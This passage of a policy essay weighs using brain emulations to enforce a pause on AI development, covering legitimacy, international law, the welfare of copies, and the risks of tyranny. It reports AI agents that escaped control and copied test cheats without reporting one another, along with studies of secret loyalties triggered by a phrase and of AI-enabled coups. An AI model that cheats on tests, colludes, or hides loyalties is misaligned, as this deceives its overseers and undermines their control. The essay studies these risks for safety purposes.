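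The agents that escaped control at OpenAI in 2026 are an example from less controlled conditions. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly the agents influenced one another, because those that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

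The choice of mind also made a large difference. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests a well-chosen lineage might resist pressure that would corrupt another. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another.

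Vaid's results give some support to resets. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the influence, at least when only the notes carried over.

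Bad ideas can nevertheless survive in a group's written records. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that some ideas spread between AI agents and survived the erasure of the agents' working memory because the agents had saved them in files. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

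A group can also preserve an opinion without any files. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the current opinions of the whole group and asked it to choose between two positions. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first position closely followed

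*P* = ½ × (tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*)) + 1)

Here *m* is the group's lean, from −1 if everyone holds the second position to +1 if everyone holds the first. *h* is the agent's own preference for the first position, and *β* is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. With *β* at 2 and *h* at 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first position 60 percent of the time. If 96 percent of the group holds the second position, the agent chooses the first only about 4 percent of the time, so the majority persists.

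In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On a question where the group had a stronger preference, even 225 unyielding agents could not change its view permanently. Emulations that believed firmly in the pause might be equally hard to sway. If their belief was weak, replacing corrupted officers one at a time would put each fresh copy among colleagues who had already changed their minds. To clear out the corruption, operators might have to reset the whole force at once and withhold its records, leaving the enforcers with no knowledge of the projects they had been watching.

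## Who could give them authority, and on what terms could they serve?

A force of emulations might become strong enough to close any AI project without having the right to do so. Philosophers call an authority effective if people follow its orders, and legitimate if it also has the right to give them. A gang that controls a town is effective but not legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys the main accounts of what legitimacy requires. Philosophers devised most of them for states, but they also apply to a world police force.

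### Consent, procedure, accountability and rights

John Locke argued in the 17th century that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. David Hume replied that nearly all states began in violence, so few could pass this test. By that test, a world police force would need the consent of 8 billion people. Governments could agree on their citizens' behalf, but the philosopher Allen Buchanan points out that governments are often the worst violators of human rights, so he does not think their consent is enough. He does not think it is necessary either, because international law already binds governments to some rules they never accepted. Treaty inspectors would at least have the consent of the states they inspected, while a guardian acting alone would not have anyone's consent.

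Other philosophers care more about whether people can take part in decisions. Arash Abizadeh argues that a border coerces foreigners as well as citizens, so in a democracy both should have a say in how it is controlled. By the same reasoning, researchers everywhere should have a say in a worldwide ban on AI research. Buchanan cares more about accountability than about equal votes for every state. He worries that a technocratic elite is gaining power over global affairs without answering to ordinary people, and a few thousand copies of one mind in a guarded data centre would be an extreme example of such an elite.

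Buchanan also says other states should recognise a new political body only if it protects basic human rights, treats outsiders justly and has not usurped power. A force that took over its host country would fail the last test even if it then governed well.

Joseph Raz's account is more favourable to the proposal. He thinks an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Everybody has a strong reason not to cause a catastrophe, and a company racing its rivals may judge the danger badly. Enforcers who judged it better could have authority over dangerous training runs, but not over matters where their judgement was no better than other people's. The account therefore supports only a narrow mandate.

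Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose three tests for global institutions. An institution must not contribute to grave injustice, there must be no obvious alternative that would do better, and it must follow its own rules. If human inspectors, sensors and AI agents can verify a pause about as well as emulations can, an emulation force fails the second test. The first test also covers how the force treats its own members, since an inspectorate staffed by slaves would be a grave injustice however well it worked.

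### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions: consent from the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Sabotage of another country's AI data would need to fall under one of these exceptions if it was serious enough to count as force.

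| Who authorises the emulations | What they could lawfully do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Enforce its laws at home; use force abroad only under one of the exceptions | Other governments would see a national weapon |
| A coalition | Enforce the pause in member states, as far as each agrees | Members cannot consent for outsiders |
| UN Security Council | Use force against any state | Any of five permanent members can veto it |
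| A new treaty body | Inspect members and apply the penalties they accepted | States can refuse to join |
| AI developers | Only what the law allows private companies | They have no right to police their rivals |

The Security Council has the widest legal power, but the United States and China have the leading AI companies and can both veto its decisions. The Council could therefore probably authorise action only against weaker countries. A new treaty body looks better because its members would have agreed to the inspections and could help write the rules, though it would lack that basis for authority over a country that stayed out.

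Self-defence is a poor legal justification for using force to stop a dangerous training run. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, distinguishes pre-emptive force, used against an attack that seems imminent, from preventive force, used against a more distant threat. Lawyers often accept pre-emptive force as self-defence, but the state that strikes first has to show that the attack it feared was real and imminent. A project that might lose control of a superintelligence next year is a more distant threat, and its developers may not intend to attack anybody.

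In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan considered such threats. UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN* reports that the panel accepted pre-emptive self-defence when an attack was truly imminent, and thought the Security Council might have to act earlier against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The panel did not recommend the wider right of self-defence that Washington had hoped for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*. The panel wanted any use of force to match the threat, have no hidden agenda and not make matters worse. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could easily fail the last condition.

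Article XII of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It tries to widen what the law allows. It cites the Charter's right of self-defence and says the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence projects. Parties could consent in advance to such action on their own territory, which would bring it under the consent exception. A country that had not signed could reply that the parties had simply redefined what counts as an attack.

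Even in a lawful war, enforcers could legally bomb only some data centres. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that commercial data centres may be military targets if they support military uses of AI. Attackers would still have to take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. A data centre training a dangerous model for civilian customers might therefore be an unlawful target, even if it were the one the enforcers most wanted to stop.

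Existing law also does little to regulate a weapon before anybody uses it. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law leaves the development of disruptive military technology largely to defence contractors and military commanders. He proposes a body of law for the period before war. A treaty on AI could supply some of that law, and would need to cover the emulated police as well as the projects they policed.

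Powerful states may ignore all these rules. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States used to offer legal justifications, even strained ones, for using force, and no longer does. If that is right, the law might do little to restrain a state that hosted the emulations. Other governments would then have less reason to trust the host's promise to use them only against dangerous AI.

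### Supervising a faster mind

A court that meets once a month could not closely supervise an enforcer running at 1,000 times human speed, which could think for 82 subjective years between sittings. If the enforcer wrote 1,000 words of notes each subjective day, it would produce a million words every real day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 120,000, so each enforcer would need eight or nine full-time readers.

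Supervisors could perhaps ignore most of this and concentrate on what the enforcers do, since raids and arrests happen at human speed. But they would have to judge each request on a case that the enforcers had spent subjective years preparing. ICT4Peace describes a similar problem in war, where AI-assisted targeting can leave people formally involved while eroding the judgement that the law requires. Actions over a network are even harder to supervise, because the enforcers could finish them before a judge had time to review the request.

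One remedy is to fix the rules in advance. A treaty might allow the enforcers to disconnect any undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 chips but require a court order for everything else. Fixed rules work well for things that inspectors can count, but badly for judgements about which research is dangerous. Fast minds would also have a long time to search for loopholes. If legislators took a year to close one, a planner running at 1,000 times human speed would have had 1,000 subjective years to use it.

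Another option is to require a delay before any irreversible action. Three days might be enough for a court to hear both sides before the enforcers destroyed a laboratory's equipment. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s can cross MIRI's proposed training limit in three hours, or 24 times during the delay. The enforcers could cut the cluster's power immediately and wait for permission before destroying anything. That would be a sensible compromise for most projects, though a power cut can also do permanent harm if a hospital uses the same data centre.

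Other emulations could review decisions as fast as the enforcers made them. The reviewers would need to be emulations of different people, because copies of the enforcers would probably repeat their mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the commanders of the Soviet submarine B-59 considered a nuclear attack on American ships. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, did not believe the Americans were attacking and refused his consent, which under Soviet rules prevented the launch. A copy of an officer who wanted to fire would have been a much weaker check. But even with independent reviewers, human supervisors would be relying on one group of fast minds to tell them whether another was behaving properly.

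The simplest remedy is to slow the enforcers to human speed whenever they have power to act, and let them run fast only while they study evidence. They would lose some of their advantage against an AI that was already running, but not much against a construction project.

Resets also create a difficulty for any court. If a copy wrongly orders a raid and its operators delete it that evening, nobody can question it, and its replacement will not remember the raid. A court would need the operators to keep the saved state of every officer who used force. But a promise to delete inspectors' memories might persuade a government to admit them to secret sites, and keeping saved states would conflict with that promise.

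### Whom would they represent?

Participants in the 2025 online discussion of uploading disagreed about whom to upload first. Under the original proposal, the first few groups would be strong in philosophy, so that they would not permanently impose an early mistake on everybody else. A critic replied that many people would oppose this because the candidates would not share their views or represent humanity's. Philosophical ability is correlated with atheism, for example, so religious people would have few representatives among the first uploads. The critic also asked why people who had gained so much power would upload anybody else.

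The author argued that uploading should begin with more than ten people and perhaps eventually include everyone. If some turned out to be dangerous, the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. The author did not believe in a single set of "human values" and thought any method of combining everyone's values would be rather arbitrary. The author preferred to let individuals pursue their own values and work out their differences.

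This does not really answer the critic. The author admitted that they could not guarantee themselves a place in the first group, and said that, if included, they would probably try to upload many "rationalists" next, members of the online community where the discussion took place. That may have been an honest prediction of what most people would do, but it is also what the critic feared. People outside the first group would have to hope that its members chose to share their power.

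Representation matters less for inspectors than for rulers. Few people expect a tax office's staff to be representative of the population, as long as the public can change the tax laws. Similarly, a treaty body could write the rules and emulations could apply them. But a guardian acting alone would also make the rules, and the people willing to become one would be unusual not only in their philosophy but also in their willingness to let technicians destroy their brains and operators delete their copies.

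### Acting without full consent

Suppose a government learns that a foreign project will probably lose control of a superintelligence within a few weeks. The project's own government refuses to intervene, and a veto has blocked the Security Council. If the enforcers wait for everyone's consent, the project will go ahead without the consent of the billions of people it endangers. Even a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Whether or not the enforcers act, some people will face coercion or danger they didn't agree to.

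Two theories of authority support intervention here. David Estlund argues that a refusal to accept an authority can be invalid under certain conditions, and refusing to stop a project that may kill everyone seems a good candidate. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist theory, under which an authority is legitimate to the extent that it makes people carry out duties they already had. Most people would also let a fire brigade demolish a house to save a town, even if the owner objected.

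This is a strong argument for one limited intervention, provided the evidence is good and milder measures have failed. The enforcers should explain themselves afterwards and leave decisions about humanity's future to a wider process. But a successful intervention would remove the best proof that it had been necessary, so they would have to preserve the project's records and let outsiders examine them.

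The argument is much weaker for a standing police force. Emulations would probably take decades to develop, which would leave plenty of time to seek agreement before any emergency, and a ten-year pause could not remain an emergency throughout. John Simmons also distinguishes between justifying an institution and giving it a right to obedience, which he thinks only people's actual consent can do. On this view, the enforcers could be right to stop one project and still have no authority over the next.

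### What a volunteer can agree to

The enforcers would also have moral claims if emulations have experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. The median estimate was an 88 percent chance that some brain simulation could in principle have subjective experience, higher than for any other kind of system. The survey probably over-represented people who take the subject seriously, but even a much lower figure would matter.

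In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe how developers might mistreat an emulation named Emma. In their story, governments ban more advanced AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 companies have turned to brain emulation, which the ban permits. A company builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It tests and alters her for about 10 million subjective years, then runs copies for another 10 billion. It deceives them, punishes bad thoughts with fear and stress, and erases memories that might help them resist.

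Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs: creating Emma for this purpose, destroying copies of her, stunting her abilities, and subjecting her to suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement and disenfranchisement. The saved-state method for securing loyalty risks most of them. Operators would watch an officer's thoughts, stage false emergencies, limit its contact with the outside world and delete it after its shift.

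An upload of one volunteer would have an advantage over Emma, because the volunteer would be an adult who could consent beforehand, with the chance to discuss the plan with family, lawyers and doctors. Bradley and Saad argue that a company cannot justify shaping Emma's mind by citing the consent that the shaping produces. But they also note that people demand stronger evidence of consent when the benefits go to others, as when somebody donates a kidney to a stranger. The first volunteer would have to decide without hearing from anyone who had been an emulation.

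The volunteer also could not decide in advance what a copy would later want. Suppose one copy in 1,000 decides during its shift that it no longer wants to serve. If the force starts 10,000 fresh copies every day, ten will refuse each day, or 3,650 a year. If the operators simply reset them, each new copy will start out willing and know nothing of the refusals. A fair scheme would tell new copies how many predecessors had refused, let them ask why, and stop running copies of that volunteer if too many wanted to leave. The operators would therefore have to plan for losing the whole force.

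### When is a reset a death?

Philosophers disagree about what the copies would lose by being reset. In *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019), the physicist Adrian Kent discusses Derek Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists of psychological continuity, the close connection between earlier and later thoughts. On this view, a copy reset after an hour would lose little, because the new copy would share nearly all its memories and character. A reset after ten years would be much closer to death, since it would erase ten years of friendships, skills and changes of mind.

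Others may think that each copy becomes a separate person as soon as it starts to run. On that view, deleting it ends a life even if an identical saved state remains. Replacing every copy in a force of 10,000 each day would then kill 3.65 million people a year.

Kent thinks future discoveries might change people's views of identity. Before anybody knew about DNA, it might have seemed reasonable to consider a man a child's father if everyone, including him, behaved as though he was. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about, though it did not prove the older view wrong. A future theory of consciousness might similarly suggest that only one copy continues the original person, or that none does.

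He also asks whether running the same life many times matters as much as running many different lives. Officers on different cases would quickly diverge, so each would presumably count. But testers might put 10,000 identical copies through the same frightening emergency to measure how reliably the software runs. This would be 10,000 times as bad as a single test if each copy's experience counts separately, but no worse if identical experiences count only once.

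Operators cannot put off deletion until philosophers agree, but they can allow for being wrong. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. If the chance is 1 percent, and each deletion of such a being counts as a death, 3.65 million deletions a year would cause an expected 36,500 deaths, far more risk than people would accept from an airline.

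The operators could store finished copies instead of deleting them, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, because somebody would have to make sure the backups are never destroyed. A more generous policy would let every copy retire and keep thinking at a thousandth of human speed. If an emulation at normal speed costs $16 million a year, each retired officer would use about $16,000 of compute a year. But with 3.65 million new retirees each year, the annual bill would grow by $58 billion a year, and after three years the retirees would use more compute than the working force. Keeping fewer officers for longer would be cheaper, but it would give their loyalties more time to drift.

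### Work, pay and votes

Human soldiers often cannot leave when they like either, but they usually know when their service will end, and they have lives outside it. An emulation might not know when its service would end or have a life outside it. Bradley and Saad argue that paying Emma would be better than not paying her, but that the pay could hardly be fair while she had no other work to choose and little access to the money. Designing her to enjoy her service would not be enough either. She should be able to reflect on her values and change them, though an enforcer with that freedom might decide that the pause was wrong.

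The usual defence is that mistreating some emulations would prevent a greater evil. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities by claiming that the victims' suffering would benefit everyone else. They do not rule the defence out, but they think it would have to meet a very high standard. Enforcers who prevented human extinction would have a better claim to meet it than a company seeking cheap labour. Even then, the defence would cover only mistreatment that was necessary, and if AI agents with a weaker claim to moral consideration could do the work, very little of it would be. (Bradley and Saad think some advanced AI agents will deserve consideration too.)

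Safety and good treatment could easily conflict. Experts in the Caviola and Saad survey said that monitoring and shutdown could harm digital minds, while protections for those minds could make them harder to control. A right to mental privacy, for example, would stop operators from checking an officer's thoughts for disloyalty.

Voting rights would be harder to arrange than wages. If every running emulation had a vote, someone with enough hardware for 10,000 of them could run five million copies for an hour each in three weeks and win a national election. Giving one vote to each original person would prevent this, but thousands of copies might disagree about how to use it. If copies could vote after five years of independent life, their operators would have a reason to delete them just before they qualified. The survey's participants also pointed out that digital minds may be hard even to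 count when copies run in parallel, lie dormant, merge or lose their memories.

The public may not want to give emulations the vote. The median expert expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm, but only 30 percent would support civil rights such as self-ownership. These forecasts assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI system trained by machine learning, so people might be more generous to an emulation of somebody they had known. If they were not, the emulations controlling a police force would have human desires for freedom and respect but no lawful way to obtain them.

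## How could the enforcement power be abused?

Emulated police with no lawful way to win their freedom might turn on their owners. The owners would be dangerous too, because they could use emulations in place of people who might refuse orders. In a 2025 analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would have far fewer people to persuade.

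Copies of one person would weaken this restraint even if that person had a conscience. Suppose a president orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about 2,000 refuse, and the president finds out only after giving the order. If they are all copies who react alike, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody refuses and a 20 percent chance that everybody does. The president can find out which by first giving the order to one copy in a simulation and then resetting it. If that copy refuses, the president can reword the order or try copies of someone else.

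An honest founder could use the same method to find an officer who would never obey such an order. Shulman saw that copies could serve either a constitution or a tyranny, and he counted permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

The force would still depend on human technicians, who could go on strike. This old restraint makes emulations poorly suited to conquest, and it also protects everyone else from the emulations' owners. It would last only until robots could do the maintenance.

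### What ended past tyrannies

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether a totalitarian government could last. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the 20th century, and he argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Most people don't want to change that much, so rulers had to threaten them and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale.

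A ruler with a force of loyal copies would have willing servants from the start. If an observer also watched each of the other residents, threats might be credible with far fewer murders, because nobody could expect to go unnoticed. This regime might look milder than Stalin's and be much harder to remove.

In extracts from the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession. To survive, a regime must raise new leaders who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must let those future leaders learn from abroad or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the regime. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his argument and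 gives military defeat as the other main reason such regimes end. Clare's newer version of the profile (2024) adds resistance at home.

| What ended or softened past regimes | Examples | What a worldwide force of copies would change |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by other states | Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia | No other state could win if the force could overrule them all |
| Death of the leader | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | The enforcers would need no successors, only fresh copies |
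| Loss of belief | New leaders who had news of freer countries | There might be no freer country left, and resets would erase doubts |
| Resistance at home | Popular movements, rival factions | Observers could find the organisers early, and the police would be unlikely to change sides |

A guardian able to overrule every state could remove nearly everything in the table. A force of treaty inspectors would remove much less, because the states that sent them would keep their own armies and could go on competing. The pause itself might also help a tyranny by freezing the technology in which an isolated regime would otherwise fall furthest behind. Its rulers could then keep their successors ignorant with less risk to the regime.

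A human dictator who controlled the emulations would still die. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev, a former president of Kazakhstan, spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink called Nar. An emulation of the dictator would come closer to the life extension Nazarbayev wanted, but it could also create a succession problem, since two copies would have equally good claims to the job and might each want it.

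Readers of Caplan's extracts argued about whether a constitution could prevent all this. One thought a carefully planned world government would be fairly safe, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for extraordinary powers. Another replied that governments already ignore their written limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. A pause on AI undermines the first reader's argument, because a despot could use the danger of AI as an excuse instead for as long as the pause lasted.

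### How long a fixed goal could last

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might build an institution whose aims never change. They would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it, give the AGI the power to do so, and store copies of it in several places. The AGIs doing the daily work would learn and change, so people could later reload the original to check whether those AGIs had kept their original goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded in 2022 that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, provided it could defend itself.

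With emulations, the saved state would take the place of the stored AGI, and keeping it intact would be easy. Suppose it fills eight petabytes, each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a year, and the operators compare their copies every year and correct differences by majority vote. With three copies, the vote would get a bit wrong about once every five years. With five, that would happen about once every 1.6 billion years. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how few extra copies it could take to preserve the state almost permanently.

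Even a perfectly preserved mind would become a worse guardian as the world changed. Somebody revived from the year 1000 could hardly tell whether a computer program broke a law, and would have to rely on explanations from people with their own interests. A modern emulation would be in the same position after a few centuries of progress, unless its rulers prevented that progress. An AGI that could absorb a new field without changing its goals would do better, so these estimates of millions of years apply less well to emulations.

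Permanent enforcement would be a problem even under good rulers. An incorruptible force that had held the United States to its laws of 1789 would have upheld slavery. A constitution can allow for amendments, but the enforcers would have to accept changes that the person they were copied from might have hated, and someone trying to seize power could try to use the same procedure.

### Capture at the founding

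The easiest time to take control would be at the beginning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a head of state or company leader could have AI systems made loyal to them personally, and that a few people could have exclusive access to abilities nobody else could match. Both could happen with an emulation force, because its founders would choose the volunteer, write the mandate and own the first saved state. If they kept their success secret for six weeks and ran one copy at 1,000 times human speed, that copy would have about 115 subjective years to plan before any other government knew about it.

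Dividing control of the hardware would make abuse harder. Five governments might each hold part of a cryptographic key, and the machines would start new copies only if enough of the five agreed. Suppose each government independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse the force and a separate 10 percent chance of wanting to obstruct its proper work.

| Governments that must agree | Chance that misusers can start copies | Chance that obstructers can prevent it |
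|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three or four looks like a sensible compromise, but allied governments don't decide independently. The arrangement also works only if every machine that can run the emulations requires the key, since anybody with an unencrypted saved state could start it on a machine that didn't. A government could also seize a building where copies were already running. The founders would have to accept divided control before they had their greatest advantage, because afterwards they would have little reason to share control.

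### A loyalty hidden in the saved state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that developers could give an AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. AI systems that helped build their successors might pass it on. A plotter would need no technical skill to hide a loyalty in an emulation. The volunteer could be a devoted follower of a general or a religious leader and agree before the scan to obey whoever used a particular phrase, and every copy would remember the agreement.

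Psychological tests might uncover the volunteer's devotion, but testers would have almost no chance of guessing the phrase, because six words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 give 6.4 × 10^19 possibilities. Copies could honestly pass thousands of staged temptations, because none of the temptations would come from the person they served. Testers would be most likely to discover the plot by recognising the memory of the phrase in a copy's brain activity or by hearing about the plot from somebody else.

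The force could use several lineages and require at least one officer from each to approve a raid. If each of three lineages had an independent 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three had one would be 1 in 8,000. But lineages copied from different people would probably still share scanners and software, and a 1 percent chance that somebody had used the software to tamper with every mind would raise the chance that all three were compromised to at least 1 in 100. Fully independent lineages would need separate laboratories, and few countries could afford even one.

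Requiring every lineage to agree also wouldn't stop an officer who only wanted to prevent action. An officer loyal to one company could veto every raid on it and explain each veto as caution.

### From AI to everything else

The third kind of abuse could happen without anyone planning it. Once a force could watch the world's data centres, it could easily look for other things too. The first additions would be easy to justify, such as searching for chip smuggling or plans for an engineered pandemic. Officials might next ask it to find people who publish banned research, then people who encourage others to break the ban, and eventually people who campaign against it. 80,000 Hours describes a similar way that stable totalitarianism could arise, in which countries peacefully strengthen international institutions to reduce global risks and later find that somebody is using them to gather power.

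Preventing the abuse of other emulations would be one of the most persuasive reasons for expanding the mandate. In the 2025 online discussion of uploading, a participant feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and secretly do anything they liked to them. Governments might try to stop this, but the participant didn't expect them to keep it up. Democracies are stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, but emulations on a private server would have no such power, so over time the government would come to serve the people who could influence it. 80,000 Hours points out that rulers of simulated beings could also reset them to a point before the rulers lost control, which would give the server owners another advantage.

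The person who proposed uploading replied that nobody could predict a world of emulations well enough to rely on this argument. The aim was for well-chosen people to become early emulations and shape the culture, rules and technology of the others. The proposer also expected that a great many people would work on a plan once uploading looked practical, but admitted that humanity's record was poor, since it has laws against animal cruelty but also has factory farms. Surveillance might be easier among emulations, but the possible suffering would be much greater.

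The reply is a reasonable warning against certainty, but it doesn't address the participant's main point about power. A plan protects emulations only while somebody strong enough has a reason to follow it, and the early emulations who were supposed to shape the rules would themselves be running on somebody's servers.

An emulated police force would be well placed to look for abused emulations. If each mind needed about 1,000 H100s, it would have to run in a large data centre that the force already inspected. If better software reduced this to a dozen chips, the hardware would fall below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the force would need to search offices and homes. Many decent people would support those searches. The force would then have the right to enter almost any building, and a later government would inherit that right.

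Public logs could make such changes visible. The force would publish an entry for every search, seizure and arrest, including the rule that permitted it. Each entry could contain a short digital fingerprint of the one before. Anybody who altered an old entry would then have to alter every later one, and outsiders with their own copies would notice. Journalists could use the logs to count how many searches had nothing to do with AI.

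A log of this kind proves that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the officers recorded everything they did. The force would have good reason to withhold entries that reveal military secrets or describe a dangerous training method, and it could use the same reason to withhold embarrassing ones. Even a complete log would not stop the force's powers from growing if the public approved of each addition. After a serious attack with an engineered virus, for example, most voters might, perhaps rightly, want the force to search for biological laboratories.

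### A pause that never ends

The people who run a pause will usually know more than anyone else about whether it is still necessary, but they will lose their power when it ends. They could prolong it without lying, because there will always be some AI project they cannot quite rule out. Short-lived copies would have less personal interest in prolonging the pause than human officials would, but the government hosting them might have a strong interest in doing so.

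An automatic expiry date would put the burden on those who wanted to continue. The best version would remove the force's abilities as well as its legal permission. For example, its computers could stop unless they received a new code each year, which the member states would issue only after a vote. If the chance of renewal each year is *p*, the pause lasts on average

1 / (1 − *p*)

years. With a 90 percent chance of renewal it lasts ten years on average, with 99 percent a hundred, and with 99.9 percent a thousand. A force that could frighten, flatter or blackmail a few delegates could therefore make a temporary pause practically permanent without ever breaking the rules.

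Fast emulations could also defeat the expiry, since they would have many subjective years to find a way around the code, and a host government could replace the chips that required it. States would probably be tempted to remove the expiry themselves, because a hidden AI project would only have to wait for a missed renewal vote. If they added an exception for emergencies, the enforcers would supply most of the evidence that an emergency existed.

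### Tyranny or extinction?

Caplan thinks people who want to unite the world against a great danger may be creating a greater one. In Econlib (2008) he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He especially feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would be the excuse for creating one. According to 80,000 Hours, he sees fascism and communism as movements that persuaded people they faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could overcome. Caplan concludes that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time.

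This argument is serious when applied to emulations. The police force would still exist if the danger from AI turned out to be smaller than expected or somebody found a safe way to build it. Its officers would never age, and its operators could restore their loyalty every morning, advantages no earlier world power had. People under ordinary governments can usually vote to change a mistaken AI policy, but they might not be able to under an emulation police force.

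Supporters of enforcement can answer that forgoing a pause would not prevent tyranny. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that ordinary AI development could give a company or government a loyal workforce of AI systems, without any emulations. 80,000 Hours describes how advanced AI could help a dictator defeat foreign rivals, crush resistance and solve the succession problem. In an online discussion of the coup analysis, a commenter added that anyone who seized power this way would probably also make it easy for misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it. Humanity could never recover from extinction, whereas every totalitarian regime so far has fallen, softened or lasted less than a century.

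The two sides also disagree about how likely lasting tyranny is. 80,000 Hours puts it below 1 percent in a highly simplified calculation. Caplan puts the chance that such a regime will emerge within a thousand years at 5 percent, which is only about 0.05 percent per decade if spread evenly. Neither estimate assumes that a world police force already exists, and having one would surely raise the risk a great deal.

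The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. He would call it a dark age if humanity could still recover. Some people would consider a permanent tyranny worse than extinction, because billions of people would live under it.

The following figures are hypothetical and show how these judgements combine. Each total adds the chance of extinction to the chance of permanent tyranny, counting tyranny first as equally bad as extinction and then as three times as bad.

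| Choice | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Total if equally bad | Total if tyranny is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 2% | 12 | 16 |
| Treaty with human inspectors | 6% | 1% | 7 | 9 |
| Emulations able to overrule states | 4% | 4% | 8 | 16 |

With these numbers, the emulations do better than no pause if tyranny and extinction are equally bad, but no better if tyranny is three times as bad. The treaty does best in both cases, although it prevents fewer extinctions than the emulations do. Caplan's warning therefore applies most strongly to a guardian that can overrule governments, particularly while a treaty is still possible. It applies much less to a few emulated inspectors who can report a violation but depend on rival states to act on it.

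## How long could the pause hold, and what would end it?

A pause probably gets harder to enforce every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power. If the operations needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, they would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. To hold AI at the same level, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would then have to drop from 10^24 operations to 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 can perform in under five hours.

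### How fast the limit would have to fall

Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from MIRI, gives a final estimate of about twentyfold. It measures how quickly later developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, as a covert project would be trying to do. A critic replied that newer models look better partly because their developers tune them to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low.

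The table starts from a limit of 10^24 operations and shows how quickly 16 H100s could reach the limit as it is lowered. That is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Today it would need two years.

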